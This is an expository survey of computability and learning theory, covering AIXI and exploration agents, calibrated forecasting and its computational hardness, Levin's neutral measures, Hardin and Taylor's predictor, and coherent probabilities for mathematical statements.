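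Wyeth and Hutter prove that for continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable utilities, the optimal Choquet value, viewed from the start, is lower semicomputable. This helps show that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with bounded resources, converges. But they note that the proof for ε-optimal AIXI needed only limit-computable values, so their result doesn't directly improve that agent's computability level. Lower semicomputability can fail when rewards are negative. The recursive value is still limit computable if the rewards are bounded, because a machine with a halting oracle can then look far enough ahead.

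### What AIXI may never learn

Hutter's agent, AIXI, learns to predict the results of its own policy, but it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that with a bad universal prior, AIXI can follow an inferior policy forever. It is therefore not guaranteed to converge to optimal behaviour in every computable environment, although it was once expected to.

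For example, suppose the prior gives 90% of its weight to the hypothesis that any departure from a policy π leads to zero reward forever, and this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the rest of the mixture as long as the agent follows π. Following π provides no evidence against the hypothesis, so its weight stays at 90%. The expected value of departing from π is therefore at most 0.1, and AIXI keeps following π whenever the expected value of doing so is higher.

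### Agents that seek knowledge

Laurent Orseau proposed agents that pursue knowledge instead of reward. An entropy-seeking agent prefers actions whose results are hard to predict. An information-seeking agent prefers actions that it expects to change its beliefs about which environment it is in. Given a stream of fair coin flips, the entropy-seeking agent may watch forever, because each flip provides one bit of entropy, while the information-seeking agent has no reason to keep watching once it knows that the coin is fair.

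Both agents need a normalised mixture, as an example from Leike and Hutter shows. Two environments are equally likely. Action α produces a percept with probability 0.1, and the percept reveals which environment is real. Action β produces a percept with probability 0.5, but the percept is the same in both environments. Without normalisation, the entropy formula gives α about 0.43 and β 0.5, so the agent chooses β, which provides no information about which environment is real. After normalisation, α scores 1 and β scores 0.

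If the agents look ahead to a fixed, computable horizon, their optimal policies are Δ₃ and their ε-optimal policies are limit computable, as for AIXI. With an infinite discounted horizon, the known upper bounds are one level higher. Entropy can fall as the agent looks further ahead, so the estimates no longer rise steadily as they do for rewards.

An infinite horizon can also make it impossible to evaluate a known policy. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) considers a world with one hidden bit and a policy that waits while it runs a program, then reveals the bit if the program halts. If an objective gives the same credit for learning the bit early or late, estimating this policy's score closely enough would decide whether the program halts. With a fixed horizon, an algorithm only has to run the program up to that horizon.

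### Combining reward and exploration

A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the average gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero with probability one. The gap at each step is the difference between the future reward the agent can expect and what the best policy could expect from the same history. The agent may still act badly infinitely often, as long as this becomes rare. It may also do permanent damage. If it explores into a state where every future reward is 0, the gap is zero from then on, because no policy could do better.

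Whether a weakly asymptotically optimal policy exists depends on how future rewards are discounted. The effective horizon H is the number of steps after which only a fraction ε of the remaining weight is left, and it must grow more slowly than the agent's age t. If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the horizon for ε = 0.01 is always 44 steps. If the weights are 1/t², the agent must look about t steps ahead to cover half of the remaining weight, and no such policy exists.

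Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp achieves weak asymptotic optimality by adding exploration to AIXI. At step t, it checks whether the best information-seeking policy would gain more information than a threshold εₜ. If so, it follows that policy for one effective horizon; otherwise, it acts as AIXI for one step. BayesExp is Δ₃ because it uses exactly optimal policies for both tasks.

Leike and Hutter replace the optimal policies with nearly optimal ones, whose allowed distance from optimal shrinks over time. The resulting agent is limit computable and weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. Their proof requires a computable threshold εₜ that never increases and goes to zero slowly enough that H/(t εₜ) also goes to zero, where H is the effective horizon for εₜ.

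The second condition keeps exploration rare. If each exploration phase gains roughly εₜ and the amount to learn is limited, the agent needs about 1/εₜ phases by step t, which take H/εₜ steps in total. The share of steps spent exploring is then roughly H/(t εₜ). With the discount of 0.9 and εₜ = 1/√t, this ratio falls from 0.44 at step 10,000 to below 0.01 at step 100 million.

Leike and Hutter expect that the original BayesExp is not limit computable, but they have not proved it.

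## Can a forecaster that is calibrated on any data be built?

Solomonoff induction learns to predict any computable source, but no algorithm can carry it out. Calibration is a more modest goal. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which it announced a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other forecast it uses. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can guarantee this on any data. Hart (2023), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that their 1991 report wasn't published as a paper until 1998, after many rejections on the grounds that the result "cannot be true". Simple algorithms can now guarantee calibration, as long as they have a source of randomness that the weather doesn't depend on.

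The calibration score measures how far a forecaster is from this ideal. After T days, let n(d) be the number of days with forecast d, and a(d) the fraction of those days on which it rained. The score is

K = Σ (n(d)/T) · |a(d) − d|,

where the sum runs over all forecasts d used so far. Suppose a forecaster says 30% on six days, three of them rainy, and 80% on four days, three of them rainy. The errors are 0.2 and 0.05, so K = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

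A low score doesn't require much skill. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster that always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated. But calibrated forecasts are useful for decisions. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who wants an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 70%. If every city's forecasts are calibrated, the traveller can use the same rule everywhere.

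### Rain whenever the forecast is below one half

In 1982 Philip Dawid proved that a Bayesian forecaster who conditions on each day's weather assigns probability one to being calibrated in the long run. But that probability is the forecaster's own, and the actual weather may follow a sequence to which the forecaster gave probability zero. In 1985 Oakes proved that no deterministic forecasting method is calibrated on every sequence, and Dawid replied with a simple example of this.

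In this example, it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%. Rain always follows a forecast below 50%, so each of those forecasts is too low by more than 1/2. Rain never follows any other forecast, so each of those is too high by at least 1/2. The score is therefore at least 1/2 every day. If the forecaster is computable, so is the weather sequence on which it fails, as with the sequence used to show that Solomonoff's prior is incomputable.

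The example requires the weather to depend on the forecast. A forecaster can prevent this by drawing each forecast at random. An opponent, the rainmaker, may know the forecaster's method and the whole history, and therefore the probability of each possible forecast today, but must choose the weather without seeing which forecast is drawn.

Suppose the forecaster flips a coin each day to choose between 45% and 55%. The rainmaker can no longer make it rain only on the 45% days, so in the long run it rains about equally often after both forecasts. If it rains on half of all days, each forecast is off by only 5 percentage points. But if it rains every day, both forecasts are far too low, so the forecaster must also adjust its probabilities in response to its past errors.

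### Hart's proof

In 1995, Sergiu Hart found a short proof that some random strategy works against every rainmaker. The proof uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for two-player games in which each player has finitely many strategies. A mixed strategy chooses among a player's strategies at random, with fixed probabilities.

In the form Hart uses, the theorem is that if, for every mixed strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster has some reply that keeps the expected score at or below s, then a single mixed strategy of the forecaster does so against every rainmaker. This doesn't follow from logic alone, just as every child having a mother doesn't mean that one woman is the mother of all children. The step also fails without mixed strategies. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side. That player can win against heads by playing heads and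 against tails by playing tails, but neither reply wins against both.

The proof still needs a good reply to a known rainmaker. Suppose the possible forecasts are the N fractions 1/(2N), 3/(2N), …, (2N − 1)/(2N). A forecaster that knows the rainmaker's strategy can calculate the probability p of rain each day, given the history. It announces the forecast nearest to p, which is at most 1/(2N) away, so rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the score.

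The rest of the score comes from chance. For each forecast d, let S(d) be the sum of a − p over the days with that forecast, where a is 1 if it rains and 0 if not. Given the past, each term has mean zero, so the product of terms from two different days averages to zero. The square of a single term averages p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. Therefore

E[S(d)²] ≤ E[n(d)]/4, and so E|S(d)| ≤ ½ √E[n(d)].

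The N values of E[n(d)] add up to T, so the sum of their square roots is largest when each equals T/N. The expected sizes of the S(d) therefore add up to at most ½√(NT). Dividing by T gives ½√(N/T), which is at most 1/(2N) when T ≥ N³. With the rounding error added, the expected score is at most 1/N.

There are finitely many days, possible forecasts and kinds of weather, so the minimax theorem applies. The forecaster therefore has a mixed strategy with an expected score of at most 1/N after N³ days against every rainmaker.

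### A thousand days and 10¹³⁰⁰ histories

With N = 10, the possible forecasts are 5%, 15%, …, 95%, and 1,000 days are enough for an expected error of at most 0.1. Each day has 20 possible combinations of ten forecasts and two kinds of weather, so there are 20⁹⁹⁹, or about 10¹³⁰⁰, possible histories before the last day. A full strategy lists ten probabilities for each history.

Hart notes that his proof shows that a calibrated procedure exists but doesn't construct one. But the game is finite and every score is a fraction, so an algorithm can write out the whole game and find the best mixed strategy by linear programming. One program can do this for every N, so the strategy is computable, although no computer could finish the calculation for N = 10.

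### An explicit procedure

Foster and Hart describe a procedure simple enough to run by hand. The possible forecasts are 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1. Each has an error e(d), which is the fraction of its days with rain minus d, or zero if the forecaster has not yet used d. Each day the forecaster does one of two things:

- If some forecast has error zero, announce it.
- Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts c₁ and c₂ with e(c₁) > 0 > e(c₂). Announce c₁ with probability |e(c₂)| / (|e(c₁)| + |e(c₂)|), and c₂ otherwise.

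Such neighbours always exist in the second case, because a forecast of 0% can only be too low and a forecast of 100% can only be too high. Here is how the procedure might run with N = 4, taking the lowest suitable forecast or pair each time:

| Day | Forecast | Weather | Error of that forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | Rain | +1 |
| 2 | 25% | Dry | −0.25 |
| 3 | 50% | Rain | +0.5 |
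| 4 | 75% | Dry | −0.75 |
| 5 | 100% | Dry | −1 |
| 6 | 0% with probability 0.2, 25% with probability 0.8; the draw gives 25% | Rain | +0.25 |
| 7 | 50% with probability 0.6, 75% with probability 0.4; the draw gives 75% | Rain | −0.25 |

On day 8 the forecaster announces 50% with probability 1/3 and 75% with probability 2/3. So far it has rained too often after 50% and too rarely after 75%. Rain would therefore increase the first error and reduce the second, and a dry day would do the opposite.

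To see why this balance works, let X be the sum of n(d)e(d)² over all forecasts. After a forecast c and weather a, X changes by 2e(c)(a − c) − e(c)², plus a remainder that becomes negligible as c is used more. On day 8, the expected value of e(c)(a − c) is

- (1/3)(0.5)(0.5) − (2/3)(0.25)(0.25) = 1/24 if it rains, and
- −(1/3)(0.5)(0.5) + (2/3)(0.25)(0.75) = 1/24 if it doesn't.

Whatever the rainmaker chooses, the expected value of e(c)² is 1/8, so X changes by 1/12 − 1/8 = −1/24 on average, apart from the remainder.

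In general, the expected change is at most 1/(4N²) a day, apart from the remainders, so the expected score is at most 1/(2N) in the long run. No method restricted to these forecasts can guarantee less, because the chance of rain might be 1/(2N) every day, halfway between the two lowest forecasts. With N = 5, the forecaster reaches a long-run error of 0.1 by keeping two counts for each of six forecasts. Mannor and Stoltz (2010), in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration*, bring the error down to zero by using finer and finer grids for longer and longer periods.

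Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because the procedure balances past errors and doesn't try to predict tomorrow's weather. Apart from its random draws, it is an algorithm. If a computable list of digits replaced the coin flips, the forecaster would be deterministic again, and it would be miscalibrated if it rained on exactly the days with a forecast below 50%.

### Minimax and fixed points

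The ordinary score counts forecasts of 69.9% and 70% separately. Foster and Hart's continuous calibration instead uses overlapping bins, and a forecast's share in each bin varies continuously with the forecast. With bins at 0%, 50% and 100%, for example, a forecast of 40% might count four-fifths towards the 50% bin and one-fifth towards the 0% bin.

A deterministic forecaster can meet this weaker standard on all data, even if the rainmaker sees each forecast first. Suppose it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The forecaster can alternate between forecasts just below and just above 50%, so it rains on half the days. Both forecasts belong almost entirely to the same bin, so their errors cancel.

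For each possible forecast c, the forecaster averages the past errors of the bins, weighted by c's share in each. This average is a continuous function of c, written f(c). The forecaster then needs a c for which f(c)·(a − c) ≤ 0 for every possible outcome a. If the only outcomes are rain and no rain, such a c exists by the intermediate value theorem. With more outcomes, forecasts are vectors, and the proof applies Brouwer's fixed point theorem to the map that sends c to the permitted forecast nearest to c + f(c).

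Foster and Hart divide calibration procedures into two types. The first solves a minimax problem each day, makes random forecasts and is calibrated in the ordinary sense. The second finds a fixed point each day. It can either make deterministic forecasts and be continuously calibrated, or choose randomly between nearby forecasts and be calibrated in the ordinary sense.

Some computable maps have no computable fixed point, but this does not make continuous calibration incomputable. On day t, it is enough to satisfy the inequality to within 1/t, because the extra errors then add up slowly enough to vanish in the average. If the bins are computable, an algorithm can find such a forecast by search, as it can for approximate fixed points. (Neutral measures, which give a universal forecaster, also come from a fixed point theorem, but no algorithm can compute one.)

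The two types differ more in how much computation they need. A linear program solves a minimax problem in time polynomial in the size of its table, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding fixed points in general. The two types also lead to different results when players of a game respond to the forecasts. Average play approaches a correlated equilibrium under ordinary calibration, meaning the players' choices may depend on a shared random signal, while under deterministic continuous calibration play is close to a Nash equilibrium in almost every round.

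### From calibration to Nash equilibria

*(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Hazan and Kakade, 2012) uses this connection to Nash equilibria to show that calibration may be hard to achieve efficiently. Weak calibration, a version of continuous calibration, divides the space of forecasts into small simplices (triangles, when there are three outcomes) and splits each forecast between the corners of its simplex.

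Consider a game in which two players have d actions each and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A pair of mixed strategies is an approximate Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain more than a small amount by switching. To find one, Hazan and Kakade use a weak calibration algorithm to forecast which of the d² pairs of actions will occur. Each round has three steps:

1. The algorithm announces a forecast p, which gives every pair of actions a probability.
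2. Each player chooses a best response to what p implies about the other player. Best responses can jump, so the players average them over small changes to p.
3. The players draw their actions from these responses, and the algorithm receives the pair as the outcome.

At the end, we pick a round at random, pick a corner close to its forecast, and return the players' responses to that corner.

This works because outcomes that follow forecasts near p come from almost the same distribution, the responses to p. If the forecasts are calibrated, the average of these outcomes is close to p. So p is close to the responses to p, which means each player's strategy is nearly a best response to the other's.

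Suppose d is above 2 and ε is below 1/d³. If the simplices have diameter at most ε and the calibration error is at most F, then with probability above 1/2 the result is an equilibrium to within 4F + 22dε^(1/3). With ten actions (d = 10), even ε = 10⁻⁹ makes the second term 0.22, so a useful answer requires very fine forecasts.

A weak calibration algorithm would give a fast randomised method for finding approximate Nash equilibria if, for some constant c > 0, its error were at most ε^c at every precision ε, and its total running time were polynomial in 1/ε and the number of outcomes. Chen, Deng and Teng showed that such a method would solve every problem in the class PPAD in randomised polynomial time.

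### PPAD and what remains unproved

Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD in 1994 to classify search problems that always have a solution. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) defines it as the class of problems that reduce in polynomial time to End-of-Line. In End-of-Line, two circuits describe a graph with 2ʳ nodes by computing the node before and the node after any given node. One node has a successor but no predecessor, so a line starts there. The line must end somewhere, and the task is to find its end, or an end of any other line. With r = 100 there are about 10³⁰ nodes, and following the line could take nearly that many steps.

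Nobody has proved that End-of-Line lacks a fast algorithm, so the hardness of weak calibration is conditional. Such a proof would also show that P does not equal NP, because proposed solutions to End-of-Line are easy to check, and if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find one. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The hardness results in *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (November 2026) also still depend on the assumption that PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithms.

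In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that deciding whether certain logical formulas can be made true takes exponential time. The new algorithm takes less than exponential time but more than polynomial time, so it leaves Hazan and Kakade's assumption open. It also has no practical effect. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

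Hazan and Kakade's result applies when the number of outcomes and the precision can both grow. When the only outcomes are rain and no rain, Foster and Hart's procedure needs little computation. Approximate equilibria are also easier to find at a fixed accuracy ε. An algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds one in about N^(log N/ε²) steps for a game with N actions. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) shows that this is close to the best possible if stronger conjectures about PPAD hold.

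### Many outcomes

Ordinary calibration also takes much more computation as the number of outcomes grows, because a grid of forecasts needs far more points. For A outcomes, the number of steps Mannor and Stoltz's procedure takes each day grows like ε^−(A+1). With ten outcomes and ε = 0.1, this is about 100 billion steps, ignoring constants.

Hazan and Kakade left open whether ordinary calibration has an efficient algorithm. Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, partly answered this by showing that for any fixed accuracy ε, polynomially many rounds in the number of outcomes d are enough. Peng also proved a lower bound, which *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) states as d^Ω(log 1/ε) rounds in the worst case. No method can therefore run in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε, since it must make a forecast in every round. Unlike the hardness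 of weak calibration, this bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

*High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) reduces the number of rounds needed from Peng's roughly d^(1/ε²) to d^O(1/ε), with a much simpler algorithm. Each day, the algorithm stores a weighted average of all past outcomes, with weights proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, starting from the most recent. It then picks one of the stored averages at random, using the same weights. For example, after a rainy day, a dry day and another rainy day, the stored averages are 100%, 25% and 78%. The algorithm then forecasts a 78% chance of rain with probability 15/23, 25% with probability 5/23, and 100% with probability 3/23.

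### How quickly the error can fall

For a single yes-or-no event, Hart's figure of N³ days for an error of 1/N implies an average error of order T^(−1/3) after T days. Researchers usually report the total error, which is T times larger and therefore of order T^(2/3). Nobody improved on the exponent 2/3 for over two decades, until Dagan and colleagues lowered it by an unspecified constant in 2025.

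Calibration can be reduced to a game on a row of cells. In each turn, the first player points to an empty cell. The second player may remove any of the minuses to the left of that cell and any of the pluses to its right, then puts a plus or a minus in the cell. The signs represent errors in the forecaster's record, and the second player tries to leave as few signs as possible. A good strategy for the second player gives a forecaster with a low calibration error.

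*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives a better strategy for this game, with the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.66294. Ignoring constants, this lowers the bound on the average error after a billion days only slightly, from 0.001 to about 0.00093. The best lower bound, a total error of order T^0.54389, would allow an average error as low as about 0.00008. For smooth calibration, a close relative of continuous calibration, *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) shows that the known total error of order √T is the best possible.

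Following Hart, Dai and Fishelson first assume that the forecaster knows each day's probability of rain and then apply the minimax theorem, so their proof doesn't give an efficient algorithm. Zhang's *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) does give an efficient forecaster, with an error exponent below 2/3 by an unspecified amount.

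## Which forecasters rest on proofs that give no method?

Hart's minimax argument proved that a calibrated forecaster exists without constructing one, but the game was finite, so an algorithm could find the forecaster by search. Two other forecasters have no such algorithm. Leonid Levin's neutral measure is a probability measure that no data can provide evidence against. Christopher Hardin and Alan Taylor's predictor guesses the present value of any function from its past values and is wrong at very few times. A machine can approach a neutral measure in the limit, but no sequence of computable guesses converges to Hardin and Taylor's predictor.

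### Testing a probability measure

Suppose a ruling party wins at least 99 percent of the vote in 30 elections in a row, and in every second election the first digit after the decimal point matches the corresponding digit of π. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, credits this example to Levin. In fair elections every list of 30 digits has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so the low probability of this list is not by itself evidence of fraud. But at fair odds, a one-dollar bet on the digits of π would have paid 10¹⁵ dollars.

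Nobody would have thought of that bet in advance, so a randomness test places many bets at once. A test for a measure P on infinite binary sequences is a non-negative function that an algorithm can approximate from below and whose average under P is at most 1. Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues (2011) explain in *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* that the bound on the average stops a test from finding regularities in too many sequences. If P is computable, there is a universal test, which is at least as large as every other test up to a constant factor. A sequence is random with respect to P if its value under the universal test is finite.

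Levin extended this to measures that may not be computable, by making the measure an input to the test too. For every measure μ, the average of a uniform test t(μ, x) over sequences x drawn from μ must be at most 1. A measure μ is neutral if the universal uniform test gives t(μ, x) ≤ 1 for every sequence x. Gács named these measures in *Uniform Test of Algorithmic Randomness over a General Space*, where he points out that no experimental outcome could refute one.

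Canel (2026) describes this as hypothesis testing in *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond*. The measure μ is the null hypothesis, and an algorithm constructs an alternative from μ before seeing any data. If we could choose the alternative afterwards, we could always pick the hypothesis that the observed sequence was certain. The data refute μ if the ratio of their probability under the alternative to their probability under μ is unbounded. Under a neutral measure, the data's probability is never lower than under any alternative by more than a constant factor.

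An algorithm can also ignore μ and propose any computable measure ν as the alternative. A neutral measure therefore dominates every computable measure, as Solomonoff's prior does, and has the same kind of bound on its log loss. It also gives every computable sequence a positive probability.

### Why a neutral measure exists

We can try to build a neutral measure by starting with any measure, finding where an alternative beats it, and moving probability there. But each move changes the measure, and tests that use the new probabilities can reveal new weak points. Canel compares this to an arms race. Levin announced in 1976 that a neutral measure exists, but his paper contained no proofs.

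Gács proves it by starting with two sequences, x and y, and the measures that give probability p to x and 1 − p to y. Under each measure the test averages at most 1, so at least one of the sequences must pass, meaning its test value is at most 1. At p = 1 this must be x, and at p = 0 it must be y. The values of p at which x passes form a closed set, because a test value above 1 can be detected from finitely many facts about the measure. The same holds for y. These two closed sets cover the interval from 0 to 1 and each contains one end, so they must overlap. At any p in the overlap, both sequences pass.

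With three sequences the possible measures form a triangle, and with more they form a simplex of higher dimension. Sperner's lemma, which is also used to prove Brouwer's theorem, again implies that all the sets share a point. Every finite collection of sequences therefore has a measure under which they all pass, and by compactness there is a single measure under which all sequences pass.

Day and Miller, in *Randomness for Non-Computable Measures*, use Kakutani's fixed point theorem. For each length n, the theorem guarantees a measure that gives every string of that length at least as much probability as the alternative built from the measure itself. Compactness then gives a single measure that works for every length. According to Day and Miller, every known proof that such a measure exists uses a fixed point theorem or something equivalent.

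The argument fails without compactness. Gács shows that there is no neutral measure for a random whole number. For any candidate measure μ, let a test assign to each number x the largest k for which μ puts more than 1 − 2⁻ᵏ of its probability below x. The numbers with a value of at least k have a total probability below 2⁻ᵏ, so the test's average under μ is at most 1. But its values grow without bound as x increases, so μ is not neutral.

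Canel shows that the fixed point argument works for any test, not just the universal one, and uses it to prove that Gibbs measures exist. These describe physical systems in equilibrium, such as a magnet made of spins on a grid. The test redraws the spins in each block at random, with probabilities that depend on their energy and on the surrounding spins. If a measure gives every pattern at least the probability the test gives it, the measure must equal the test's output, since both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Redrawing therefore leaves the measure unchanged, which makes it a Gibbs measure. Mathematicians already knew that Gibbs measures exist, but this proof is short given the fixed point argument.

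### How hard is a neutral measure to compute?

A neutral measure is incomputable because it dominates every computable measure. The proof is the same as for Solomonoff's prior and works by building a sequence from symbols that the measure makes unlikely.

Day and Miller use a similar construction to show that no description of a neutral measure μ can be computed from every other description of μ. A description is an infinite binary sequence from which an algorithm can compute the probability of every string. From any description R, we can build a sequence that fails a test using R. This is consistent with μ being neutral, because neutrality only concerns uniform tests, which must give the same result whichever description of μ they use. But if R were computable from every other description, we could run the same test from any of them, and μ would not be neutral.

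A neutral measure therefore has no least description, and every description of it contains information that the measure doesn't determine. For a single real number, any list of approximations is enough to compute the binary digits, given one extra fact if the number is a binary fraction. A measure assigns infinitely many probabilities, so computing all their digits might require infinitely many such facts.

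Day and Miller also show that, given any description of a neutral measure, an algorithm can compute a member of each non-empty effectively closed set of binary sequences. Conversely, anything with this power can compute a neutral measure. A consistent opinion on every sentence of arithmetic has the same power. A neutral measure gives positive probability to exactly those individual sequences that are computable from all its descriptions, and at least one of them is random with respect to a fair coin.

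The leftmost-branch argument gives a neutral measure with a limit-computable description. If a measure falls behind its own alternative on some string, an algorithm can detect this in finite time, so some descriptions of neutral measures form an effectively closed set. The fixed point theorem guarantees that this set is not empty, and its leftmost member is therefore limit computable. By the low basis theorem, the set also contains a description too weak to solve the halting problem. Day and Miller remark that neutral measures are "relatively easy to find" once we know that they exist.

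Conditional probabilities are also limit computable for such a measure, as they are for Solomonoff's prior. Gács asks whether Solomonoff's method would have stronger properties if a neutral measure replaced the prior. The method would still never learn to predict some sequences, like every limit-computable forecaster. But these sequences count as random under the neutral measure, so they can't refute it in any uniform test.

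### Guessing the present from the past

Hardin and Taylor's 2008 theorem is about functions f from the real numbers, read as times, to any set S of states. A predictor must guess the value of f at time x using only the values of f before x. The theorem states that there is a predictor that, for every f, guesses wrong only on a countable and nowhere dense set of times. Nowhere dense means that every interval of time contains a smaller interval without any errors. The function f need not be continuous or follow any pattern.

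Bajpai and Velleman, in *Anonymity in Predicting the Future*, outline the strategy, which uses a well-ordering of all functions from times to states. In a well-ordering, every non-empty collection of functions has a first member. At time x, the predictor finds the first function that agrees with the true function f at all earlier times, and guesses that function's value at x.

For example, suppose the order begins with "always off" and then "on from noon onwards", and a light comes on at noon and stays on. At noon the predictor guesses "off" and is wrong. At every later time the past includes noon, which rules out "always off", so the predictor uses the second function and makes no more errors.

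Each error rules out the function that the predictor was using, so a later error involves a function further along the order. An infinite series of errors, each earlier than the last, would therefore give a collection of functions with no first member, which is impossible in a well-ordering. So every collection of errors has an earliest member. This means a gap separates each error from the next, which makes the errors nowhere dense. We can pick a different fraction from each gap, so there are only countably many errors.

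This is the same rule that Putnam recommended to scientists. If f is the n-th function on an ordinary list, the predictor makes at most n − 1 errors and doesn't need the axiom of choice. We need the axiom to well-order the set of all functions. The standard axioms of set theory do not prove that any specific formula defines such an order, even for the real numbers, because taking the first member of each set would then define a choice function for sets of real numbers. In Gödel's universe L, a formula does define such an order, but it doesn't provide an algorithm.

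The theorem also doesn't determine the guess in any particular case. For any past and any state s, we can choose a well-ordering whose first function has this past and is now in state s, so the predictor guesses s.

### Why the predictor can't be approximated

Pruss (2015) considers someone who guesses coin tosses after seeing infinitely many earlier ones, and compares what can be guaranteed with and without the axiom of choice. With the axiom, there is a strategy that makes only finitely many mistakes. Without it, guessing heads if there were infinitely many heads in the past, and tails otherwise, still guarantees infinitely many correct guesses, because the guess is the same every time and that side of the coin comes up infinitely often.

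No measurable rule can guarantee only finitely many mistakes. If the coin is fair, each toss is independent of the earlier ones, so a measurable rule guesses each toss correctly with probability 1/2, whatever happened before. The rule therefore makes infinitely many mistakes with probability one.

Hardin and Taylor's strategy makes only finitely many mistakes here, because there is a first mistake and only finitely many tosses come after any given toss. The strategy is therefore not measurable. Every rule that an algorithm can compute from the past tosses is measurable, and so is every limit of such rules. So no sequence of computable guesses can converge to the strategy's guess for every past, even with an oracle from anywhere in the arithmetical hierarchy.

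### Is it really prediction?

Hardin and Taylor write that their results "do not give a practical means of predicting the future". In a passage quoted in *How robustly can you predict the future?*, they compare the results to time dilation near a black hole, which doesn't provide a practical time machine.

*Philosophical Aspects of an Alleged Connection Between the Axiom of Choice* questions whether the theorem means that the strategy is right with probability one at a randomly chosen time. It does if we fix f first and then draw a time at random from an interval, since a countable set of times has total length zero. But the theorem gives no assurance about a time we choose in advance. An opponent can make the predictor wrong at noon every day from now on by waiting for each guess and setting the state at noon to something else. These noons are countable and nowhere dense, so the theorem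 allows an error at every one of them.

Much of the strategy's success also comes from knowing the past values of f right up to the present instant. If f is continuous, we can always guess correctly without the axiom of choice by taking the limit of those values. The theorem adds something only when f is discontinuous.

Another worry is that the strategy depends on knowing the exact time. Hardin and Taylor found a predictor that doesn't use the time, and Bajpai and Velleman found one that uses neither the time nor the speed at which it passes. Both predictors still err only on a countable, nowhere dense set of times. But a predictor that must also ignore smooth distortions of time can fail almost everywhere. Bajpai and Velleman construct a function whose past looks the same from every moment, up to such distortions, so the predictor must always guess the same state. The function takes each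 state at only countably many times, so the guess is wrong at all other times.

A machine can search for a neutral measure because it can rule out each unsuitable candidate in finite time. But it can't use a finite record of wrong guesses to rule out a candidate for Hardin and Taylor's predictor, because the theorem allows any finite set of errors.

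## Can probabilities be computed for mathematical statements?

A mathematician who hasn't worked out the 87,653rd digit of π might give a 10% chance that it is a 7. This is sensible, but it violates ordinary probability theory. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and a statement can't be less probable than one that implies it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that a perfect Bayesian must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

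To state it exactly, we fix a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A function P from sentences to probabilities is coherent if it meets two conditions:

- Every theorem has probability 1.
- If the axioms prove that φ and ψ can't both be true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent probability assignment P corresponds to a probability distribution over complete consistent theories, each of which settles every sentence. P(φ) is the probability that a theory drawn from this distribution contains φ. The axioms prove the result of every computation that halts, so a coherent reasoner is certain of all these results. It can be uncertain only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

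### Coherent beliefs and Demski's prior

Suppose an algorithm could compute a coherent P to any accuracy. We could then write a program D that estimates, to within 1/4, the probability of the sentence "D outputs 1". If the estimate is above 1/2, D outputs 0, and otherwise it outputs 1. In the first case the axioms refute the sentence, so its probability is 0 and the estimate can't be above 1/4. In the second case the axioms prove it, so its probability is 1 and the estimate must be at least 3/4. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no coherent P is computable.

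However, some coherent P is limit computable. The consistent ways to mark every sentence true or false form Kleene's effectively closed set, and the set's leftmost branch is such a P if we read "true" as probability 1 and "false" as probability 0. But it assigns every undecidable sentence probability 0 or 1, with no reason for choosing one over the other.

Abram Demski proposed a less dogmatic assignment in 2012. We draw sentences at random, giving each a positive chance, and add a sentence to a growing theory if it is consistent with the axioms and everything added so far. P(φ) is the probability that φ ends up in the theory. With probability one, every sentence and its negation are eventually drawn, and the theory ends up containing exactly one of them. Any sentence that the axioms don't refute has a positive probability, because it may be drawn first.

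An algorithm can approximate this prior by searching for contradictions only in proofs up to some length. Suppose the first two draws are A and then not-A, and the shortest refutation of A has a million steps. While the algorithm checks only shorter proofs, it accepts A and rejects not-A. Once it checks proofs of a million steps, it rejects A and accepts not-A. The algorithm finds every contradiction after a finite time, so its decisions about any finite number of draws eventually stop changing. The estimated probabilities therefore converge, but they can move up or down along the way.

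*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) uses a variant that draws random programs and treats their output as lists of sentences. At stage n it runs 2ⁿ programs, each with 2ⁿ random bits, for 2ⁿ steps. Stage 5 uses 32 × 32 = 1,024 random bits, so the exact probabilities are averages over about 10³⁰⁸ cases.

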